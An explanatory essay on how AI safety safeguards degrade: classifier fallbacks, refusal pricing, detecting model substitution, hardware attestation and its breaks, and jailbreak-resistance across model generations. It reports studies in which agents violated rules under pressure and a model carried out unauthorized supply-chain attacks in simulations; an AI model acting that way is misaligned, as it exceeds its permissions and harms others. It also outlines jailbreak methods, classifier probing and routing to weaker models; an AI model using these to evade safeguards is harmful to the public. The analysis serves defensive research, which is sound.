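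False alarms continued in computing. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and paddo points out that none of its 66 tasks are about hacking. Yet Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, another version of the same model, scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber classifiers had intervened.

Users don't always recognize a fallback. After Fable 5 returned in July, many complained that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users can't tell from a notice on each reply that fallbacks have become more common overall, so a provider should also announce when it tightens a classifier.

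Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards cause 60% fewer false positives. The model now helps anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers often have to use because they lack the source. Even so, its safeguards trigger more often than Opus 5's because Anthropic wants a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

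### Charging for refusals

In June, Anthropic didn't charge for refusals that came before any output or count them towards the customer's rate limit, so someone could test the classifiers for free as often as they liked. By September, it had begun to charge the normal price for the text the customer sent when such a refusal fell into one of three categories: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Every refusal now counts towards the rate limit. Anthropic says this is to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale.

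The charge for a blocked request is small when the question is short. Fable costs $10 per million input tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. A blocked request of 412 tokens, the length in Anthropic's example, costs about 0.4 cents, so 10,000 attempts cost $41, which wouldn't deter a criminal group or a government. For long agent tasks with 100,000 tokens in each request and no discount for repeated text, 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000.

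The rate limit may hinder probing more than the price does, since it also slows well-funded attackers. They could open more accounts, but would have to keep those accounts from looking connected.

Honest users also pay for false alarms. A scientist whose biology question falls back to Opus can pay for both the blocked request and the answer. Anthropic refunds only the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model. It limits this unfairness by charging for blocked requests only in categories where it measures few false positives.

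Cyber requests blocked before any output remain free, because the cyber classifier still blocks too much harmless work for a charge to be fair. An attacker probing that classifier for gaps therefore pays nothing for attempts it catches early, and is deterred only by the rate limit and the risk of detection. If Anthropic makes the classifier precise enough, it could charge for those refusals too.

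## AI services that must prove what software is running

Customers of an AI service can't check the model name on a reply the way a resolver checks the signature on a DNS answer, because the provider's own software writes the name.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why a provider might not run the model it advertises. The provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so needs less memory. It might also divert requests to another version when the advertised one is overloaded. A customer can look for signs of a substitution in the replies, or demand evidence from the server's hardware before sending a request.

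### Testing the replies

Cai and colleagues tried the main tests on open models such as Llama and Gemma. Anyone can download these, so the researchers had genuine copies for comparison.

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on writing style | A different model, often even one from the same family | Quantized copies |
| Asking the model what it is | A model from another family | A change of size, quantized copies, and models told to give a false name |
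| Statistical comparison of replies | Some quantized copies of large models | Quantized copies of small models, and occasional substitution |
| Benchmark scores | A much smaller model | Quantized copies, and providers that recognize the questions |
| Log probabilities | Even quantized copies | Any substitution, if the provider withholds the data |

In earlier work, style classifiers distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and large from small models in one family about 80% of the time. With quantized copies, they were correct about half the time, no better than guessing.

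The statistical comparison uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The tester collects replies to the same prompts from a genuine copy (P) and from the service (Q). The similarity k of two replies is the number of positions where they have the same token.

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the genuine copy, y and y′ are replies from the service, and E is the average. The result is near zero if replies resemble each other as much across the two sets as within them. To test whether chance could explain the result, the tester shuffles the replies between the sets 1,000 times and counts how often a result that large appears.

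Cai and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag an honest provider 5% of the time. At that setting, it detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on large models, but when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized copy, it flagged the provider about as rarely as an honest one. If the copy cost half as much to run, the provider could cut its computing bill by 10% this way and expect to pass. An honest provider can also fail, because different serving software changes the replies.

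Benchmarks can detect when a provider substitutes a much smaller model, but scores barely change when it substitutes a quantized copy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2%, its quantized copy scored 77.8%, and the 8B model scored 62.8%. A provider could still hide the 8B model by recognizing benchmark questions and sending only those to the 70B model.

Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, are the strongest of these signals, although they vary somewhat with hardware and software. The tester needs a copy of the genuine model to compare against, so this method doesn't work for closed models. The provider also has to release the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI released them for the top 20 candidates for each token, and Anthropic released none.

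Later research looks at relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for full and partial model substitution, using 16 models from 10 families. It compares the relay with a reference service, so it can expose a dishonest reseller but can't check the reference service. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) covers providers that may make a model reason less than the customer paid for, and cites work on services that fake the fingerprints such tests rely on.

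Most of these tests need many replies and give only a probability. They can't verify the one reply a doctor is about to act on, whereas a DNS resolver can verify a single answer.

Cai and colleagues consider hardware evidence the most robust option, though few providers offered it. It caused little slowdown in a test with Llama 3 8B on one GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

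### How an iPhone checks an Apple server

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a server is running. Apple has used it since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding to run on a phone or laptop. Apple built PCC mainly for privacy. The model has to read each request unencrypted, so Apple wanted users to have evidence that the server would not keep or leak the request. The same evidence also identifies the software that answers each request.

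Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process, which works roughly as follows.

1. Apple inspects each server before use and issues a certificate for its keys. The keys depend on the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip that doesn't let anyone copy them out.
2. When the server starts, it loads only code that Apple has signed, and the hardware measures that code. A measurement is a hash, which changes if anyone alters the code.
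3. Apple publishes the measurements of every production release in an append-only log. If Apple later removed an entry, others could detect it.
4. Before sending a request, the user's device gets signed attestations from a group of servers, with their measurements and public keys.
5. The device checks the certificates and compares the measurements with the log. It encrypts the request only for servers that pass, so no other server can read it.

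If no server passes, the device sends nothing. PCC therefore fails closed, and does so before the user has disclosed any data.

The public key must belong to the server that the measurements describe. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (2025), based on a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, explains that a server could otherwise present reassuring evidence and get the device to encrypt the request for a different machine.

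Apple also tries to stop attackers from steering a particular person's requests to a server they have compromised. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the load balancer suggests servers without being given the user's identity. It has access to the name of the model a request needs but not to the request's text, so attackers can't influence its choice by rewording a request, the way they did with the RouteLLM routers.

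### Where the match with DNSSEC fails

Most parts of PCC have a rough counterpart in DNSSEC.

| PCC | DNSSEC | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's certificates, which its devices already trust | The root key | The root's operators don't run the domains below it, but Apple controls the device's software, the server's software and the certificates |
| Attestation | Signature on a record | The signature covers the answer, while the attestation covers the software that will produce it |
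| Log entry | DS record | The parent zone publishes the DS record, while Apple writes its own log |
| The device withholds the request | SERVFAIL | The device refuses before sending data, the resolver after receiving it |
| None | Signed proof that a domain is unsigned | Every PCC server must attest, so removing the evidence never leads to acceptance |

The log gives weaker protection than the DS record. An attacker without the right key can't produce an answer that matches a DS record. The log doesn't stop Apple from releasing harmful software, but Apple has to list that software publicly, where researchers may find the problem. They may not find it immediately, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the software itself, and devices can use the release during that time.

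An append-only log also keeps old releases. A device that accepted every entry would accept a release with a known security hole, much as a resolver can accept an outdated proof until its signature expires. Log entries don't expire, so the device needs a separate rule for rejecting old software.

Some requests to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) involve several servers. The contents page of Apple's security guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, describes PCC servers that validate other servers' attestations for the user's device. This is similar to a phone relying on a resolver to validate DNSSEC, except that the PCC user's device has already checked which software does the validating.

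Companies that don't control their customers' devices have a harder problem. The messaging app Signal checks an attestation before it looks up a user's contacts, but the rules for accepting it are built into the app. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* that any change to the server's software therefore requires an app update.

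One proposal is to distribute evidence of what software a server is running through DNS. The name server registers a server only if its attestation meets the domain's published policy. The client fetches the attestation along with the server's address, and DNSSEC protects both from tampering. The name server also runs on attested hardware, and a public log records the policies. This gives clients something close to a DS record for software. But the system only enforces a policy written by the service's owner, so it doesn't ensure that the software is any good.

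### Google's and Meta's versions

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run Gemini models on its own chips. Google wrote that it planned to add more attestation and transparency, and that an outside auditor had validated the design. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), examined parts of the system, including the attestation, the log and the relay that hides users' IP addresses, and noted that the system relies on proprietary hardware.

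*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, ranked Apple's service ahead of Google's and Meta's. Anyone can download and examine Apple's releases, but Google had published no source code at the time, so outsiders had to rely more on its auditor.

Meta's Private Processing, which handles some AI requests in WhatsApp, had a fault that resembles the replay problem in DNSSEC. The security company Trail of Bits found that the attestations contained no random value chosen by the client, so the client could not tell whether they were recent. Until Meta fixed this, an attacker who had extracted a server's key could have kept using its old attestation indefinitely.

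Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible builds a serious problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the program that the company runs. Without reproducible builds, a reviewer can read harmless source code while the server runs a program with a backdoor.

### What researchers found in PCC

Apple doesn't have reproducible builds for PCC either, but it lets researchers run PCC releases on a Mac and has published the source code of some important parts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists a reward of up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a server.

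*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol, but found that the servers didn't always behave as documented. Each device has a long-lived token showing that it may use PCC. When the researchers overwrote this token's signature with zeros, the server still accepted the request. Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature, but the check seems to have been inactive. The servers also accepted single-use tokens between two and five times.

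These faults didn't let the researchers in without a valid one-time token, and they didn't expose anyone's requests. But they show that a check in the source code may not run, so a reviewer also has to examine the compiled program and its settings, some of which Apple can change while a server is running.

Dittmar and colleagues also ran MMLU on PCC's model. When they included five worked examples in each prompt, as Apple had in 2024, the model scored noticeably below Apple's published result. They thought differences in the setup were the most likely cause, but couldn't rule out that Apple ran a slightly different model from the one it had benchmarked. Attestation identifies a model file by its hash, so it can show whether the two models are the same only if the benchmark result is published with the hash of the model tested.

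The device automatically chooses whether to use its own model or Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and doesn't tell the user which it chose. It has no setting that restricts requests to the local model.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on a signing key that nobody can extract from the hardware. In 2025 researchers extracted such keys from Intel server processors. On AMD processors, they extracted private signing keys from software running in the protected area. The attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory. The device costs less than $1,000, according to the LessWrong comparison. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign an attestation for software that isn't running, so a customer could see evidence of the approved model and filter while different software answered.

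TEE.fail, published in October 2025, works with the current type of memory, while the earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with an older type. According to SecurityWeek, it also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the affected processor features. That matters for AI because large models usually run on GPUs.

The manufacturers don't plan to prevent this kind of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, because AMD's design wasn't meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the same position for Intel's processors, and Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its design protects against. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The TEE.fail researchers recommended software countermeasures,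 though these would probably be expensive.

How much this weakens attestation depends on whom the customer distrusts. Attestation still protects well against a remote intruder, or an employee who can't touch the servers. It protects less well against the company that owns the servers, which is the one a customer worried about substitution wants to check. DNSSEC doesn't have this problem, because a zone's owner holds the signing key and is also the party whose answers the resolver wants. Even so, a provider would have to tamper with its hardware to fake an attestation, and tampering is much harder to pass off as a mistake than a wrong model name.

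Apple has added protections against attacks like TEE.fail. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia GPUs, Google's Titan chip and Intel processors with TDX, one of the technologies that TEE.fail broke. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware that PCC uses. Attestation of parts that could leak user data must also use chips from at least two independent vendors, so someone with a stolen Intel key should still need to forge the other vendor's evidence.

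Only Apple approves the software, and Google Cloud says the layer that hosts it is open source. The arrangement protects against a failure at one chip maker, but users now depend on several companies' hardware and firmware.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Even with perfect hardware, attestation identifies a program without showing what it does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the client's test as

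A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

The client accepts program B if the attestation of its measurement m(B) is valid and the measurement is in the log L, regardless of how the program behaves.

Husain and Nguyen built two programs that process photographs and put both in a simulated log. Both programs passed the client's checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph. From that data, the researchers could reconstruct a small version of each image almost perfectly. They used their own computers, not Apple's, and had approved the program that kept the data themselves. The experiment shows the limits of the client's check, but it isn't evidence that Apple keeps photographs. In a real log, a reviewer would have a chance to find the hidden code.

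For AI safeguards, too, an attestation can show that a particular filter is loaded in front of a particular model, but not how many dangerous requests the filter misses. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests and one that stops 10% can both have valid attestations. To rely on a filter, a customer also needs test results for the exact version the attestation identifies.

The attested software may include the fallback, in which case attestation doesn't show whether the fallback was used. If a gateway lets requests through when its filter times out, its measurement is the same whether or not the filter is working. Similarly, the measurement of a release that contains a router and two models doesn't show which model answered. A provider could write the software so that it never returns unfiltered text, and reviewers could check that rule once per release.

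Attestation also does not stop a user who wants the less protected model. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the user's device performs the check, so such a user can ignore a failure. Attestation might even help them by confirming that a server has no filter.

Private services can make this kind of misuse harder to detect. Anthropic can search 30 days of stored traffic for people probing its classifiers, but PCC deletes requests and hides who sent them. PCC does limit how many requests a device can make. Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests a day with one long-lived token, but they obtained six such tokens from one device before Apple's servers stopped issuing them.

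The provider can instead run its filters inside the attested system, as Meta does with a model that checks message summaries. OpenAI plans to encrypt ChatGPT conversations so that it can't read them, but it wants automated systems to pass only serious cases to a small team of people. According to the LessWrong comparison, this exception probably wouldn't stay narrow, because the provider could later widen the criteria. If the criteria were part of the measured software, outsiders could at least see that a new release had changed them.

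## Older models that remain available

Some attackers can openly choose a less protected model instead of tricking a router or breaking a filter. A provider's API usually offers several generations of a model, other cloud companies host many of the same ones, and anyone can download certain models and run them privately. If Fable 5.1 refuses a request, the user can send it to any of these. No refusal rule inside Fable 5.1 can prevent this, because the second request never reaches it.

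An attacker who uses an older model directly ends up where a successful downgrade attack would have put them, even though no fallback occurs. As with a weak DNSSEC algorithm, adding a stronger option helps little until someone removes the old one or raises its protection to the required level. How urgent that is depends on whether older models are less protected, and the evidence is mixed.

### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

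The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks and records how long its experts take to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. Experts jailbroke the earlier system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. In AISI's experience, a jailbroken model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

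AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that one company made both, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about these tests, Davies (2025) called expert time a "pretty rough" measure and described gaps almost as large that were unrelated to age. One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

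Davies attributes the progress to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers around the model, rather than to smarter models. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Newer models are therefore better protected only if their developers have worked on protecting them. Even then the protection has limits; according to The Decoder, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours.

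An attacker may not need an old model. Even if Anthropic retired every old Claude model, the attacker could turn to another company's current model that is easier to jailbreak. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four current models with a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques. It estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $58 for Grok 4.5. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives about $278 for the next weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

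### Newer models that did worse

*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better. In other comparisons, some newer models resisted jailbreaks less well than older ones.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models using the same 7,826 harmful requests. In one method, an attacking model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies and pursues the most promising versions. In the other, it rephrases the request once, for example as a question from a researcher. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. The table combines the results of both methods.

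| Type of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| All ten types | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5.1, the newest, did worst overall. Opus 4.8 had by far the weakest refusals on cybersecurity, where Anthropic uses it as Fable's fallback, so the protection there depends on Opus being less capable rather than on its refusals. An attacker who can reach all three models can use Opus for hacking and Fable 5.1 for fraud.

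Part of Fable 5's lead comes from attempts where it returned no text, which made up 44% of its total, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, repeated rewriting succeeded at similar rates on all three models, between 10% and 12%. A single rephrasing still worked far more often on Fable 5.1 (9.5%) than on Fable 5 (0.7%). Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other models and used a different attacking model, which may account for some of that gap.

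Google's downloadable Gemma models show a similar reversal. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested them with a program that creates new attacks by varying and combining earlier ones. The attack success rates for Gemma 1 to 4 were 21%, 19%, 34% and 12%. Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in each of three runs, though three runs are too few for a statistically significant result. Mitra also had a larger model recheck a sample of the replies judged harmful, and it classified only 74% of them as harmful.

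Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had human raters judge models' answers to a fixed set of 726 prompts, half of them with images. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 4% of the text prompts and 7% of those with images, while GPT-5 did so for 26% and 27%. Claude Sonnet's rate rose from under 3% in version 3.5 to nearly 20% in version 4.5. Models from Mistral and Alibaba improved slightly. Elsewhere the paper gives overall increases of only 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which don't match these rates, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused outright less often than the older versions, which gave them more chances to write something harmful.

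Newer models can also behave worse when no user asks for harm. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts agents under pressure to reach a target in 40 scenarios and records how often they break rules to do it. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, violations fell in five and rose in four. Two of the increases were too large to attribute to sampling noise. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

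A provider therefore can't use release dates to decide which models provide the required protection. It has to test each version against each type of harm, and may find reason to keep the older model. By Franco's figures, a company that moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have become easier to exploit for fraud.

### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT twice

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers objected, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some customers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes users who had grown attached to a model known for its people-pleasing style. That style may have been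 a safety problem, since such a model can encourage a user's bad ideas.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It had already given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users adjust how warm the models' replies were. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

An old model that few people use is easier to retire, but it can still do harm. SSL 3.0 was rarely used when the POODLE attack made it a danger to nearly everyone. An old AI model doesn't expose other users' sessions this way, but a person planning a crime needs only one model that will help, however few others use it.

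The February retirement applied only to ChatGPT. GPT-4o remained in the API, where anyone with an account could reach it with a short program. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining text versions there on January 14, 2027, about 32 months after GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

### What retirement policies promise

OpenAI promises API customers a minimum notice period before it shuts down a model.

| Type of model | Minimum notice |
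|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months |
| Specialized variants and image models | 3 months |
| Previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |

OpenAI can shut down a model with less notice than usual if safety or compliance requires it. It gave only three months' notice of GPT-4o's API shutdown on October 14, 2026, and didn't explain why in its schedule. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

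The policy keeps customers from suddenly losing a model. It doesn't set a maximum age or a minimum level of protection, so a poorly protected model can remain available as long as OpenAI wants. The internet's standards body eventually told everyone to stop using SSL 3.0, but no comparable rule covers AI models.

Customers need the notice because changing a model can break working software. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) had heard that GPT-4o mini would retire on March 31, 2026, and asked on Microsoft's forum whether this included Azure, "before my prod goes down". Microsoft sets its own dates for OpenAI's models on its cloud, so a model can disappear from one company's service long before another's. OpenAI's API will offer GPT-4o mini until January 2027.

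Model names can also make it unclear what is being retired. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer pointed out that the company's deprecation list included gpt-4-turbo, a name that points to a dated version of the model, but not the dated version itself. Customers couldn't tell whether OpenAI would remove the model or only the name. The same uncertainty would make it harder to confirm that a weak model was no longer available.

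OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets businesses and universities keep selected older models in ChatGPT while they adapt. OpenAI advises developers switching models to compare the two models' outputs, speed and cost. Developers should also compare how the models handle harmful requests and hidden instructions, since a replacement can be worse at either.

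Researchers also need old models. Franco writes that testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacking model would show how much of the difference came from the attacker. That test is possible only while Fable 5 is available. Mitra was able to compare four generations of Gemma under the same conditions because anyone can still download all of them.

A provider could meet these needs without leaving an old model open to everyone with its original safeguards. It could restrict the model to vetted researchers and customers who still need to move their software to a newer one. It could also put its current classifiers in front of the old model, since they are separate programs that work without retraining the model. The classifiers might block requests that a customer's software depends on, but this would usually disrupt the customer less than losing the model. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because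 the provider would have to keep testing and maintaining safeguards for a model that few people use.

### One model under two classifiers

A customer can also get different protection from the same model on different platforms. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on August 6, 2026, to reduce false alarms, the change first reached its own apps and API. Anthropic said the update would come later to Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. In September or later, its help page still listed those platforms as waiting, although Anthropic may not have updated the note.

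In the meantime, a student with a harmless biology question was less likely to get an answer from Fable 5 on another company's cloud. It is harder to judge which platform was the easier target for an attacker, because Anthropic hasn't published how many dangerous requests each version missed.

Delay is more dangerous when an update fixes a vulnerability. If Anthropic had introduced July's classifier against a known jailbreak on one platform at a time, an attacker could have moved to a cloud that didn't have it yet. The attacker could even have inferred from the announcement that the jailbreak probably still worked elsewhere. A provider can roll out a looser filter gradually, because platforms still using the old one only block too much. A stricter filter should reach every platform at once, or the platforms without it should refuse the affected type of request until they have it.

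Fable 5 had the same name everywhere, so a customer or evaluator couldn't have told from the name which classifier would apply to a request. They would also need the classifier's version.

### When lower capability makes up for weaker safeguards

Older models are usually less capable, and Anthropic says it matches its safeguards to a model's capabilities, so lighter protection on an old model can be deliberate. Anthropic relies on the same argument when its biology fallback sends requests to Opus 5.

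The argument holds if the harm requires a skill that the old model lacks, because the old model's answers are then useless for the task, however easily an attacker can get them. Otherwise, it can fail. Suppose an old model answers 60% of an attacker's requests and a new one answers 5%, but the old model's answers are a fifth as useful. The attacker still gets more than twice as much help per request from the old model (0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12, against 0.05).

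Low capability sometimes protects a model from jailbreaks. *JailMeter* found that small models can be harder to jailbreak than large ones because they fail to follow the attacker's complicated instructions. This finding gives little reason to expect the same protection against simple requests.

An older model's lower capability makes almost no difference to harms that take little skill, and the model may still be capable enough for serious harm. AISI found that models overtook people with biology PhDs on its open-ended questions at the start of 2024. People without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. A model two generations out of date can therefore still need strong protection in biology.

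An old model can also become more useful after its release if developers improve the agent software that gives it tools and divides up its work. When AISI improved this software for one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A launch-day capability test may therefore understate what an attacker can do with the model two years later, so a provider that relies on the model's low capability has to repeat the test with current tools.

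### Models that nobody can recall

Retirement works only for models that a company hosts. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or repair its safeguards. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and whoever runs it can leave out any filters. In Mitra's tests, attacks involving cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4. This improvement doesn't affect people who keep using Gemma 3, and anyone with a copy of Gemma 4 can try to remove its refusals too.

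The gap between downloadable models and leading closed models is also shrinking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. GPT-5 will have been in OpenAI's API for 16 months when it shuts down on December 11, 2026. If GPT-5's lead over downloadable models was typical, attackers could download a model with similar hacking skills well before then.

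Retiring models on this schedule is too late to keep attackers from getting a dangerous capability, at least in hacking. It can still stop people who want an easy service and wouldn't set up their own model. But a determined attacker who loses access to the old hosted model may switch to a privately run one, where the provider can't examine traffic or close accounts.

Once anyone can download and run an equally capable model without misuse safeguards, a provider has less reason to spend heavily on those safeguards for an old hosted model. The provider still has to protect the old model's honest users from hidden instructions and bad advice, because they haven't chosen to give up that protection.

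The case for protecting the newest models becomes stronger, because attackers can't yet download an equivalent. AISI calls the time before a dangerous skill becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can fix software or prepare in other ways. The hacking results suggest that this buffer may last only a few months.

Most of the protection for downloadable models has to be in place before release. AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. Users can't switch this protection off as they can a filter, but AISI considers it unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice.
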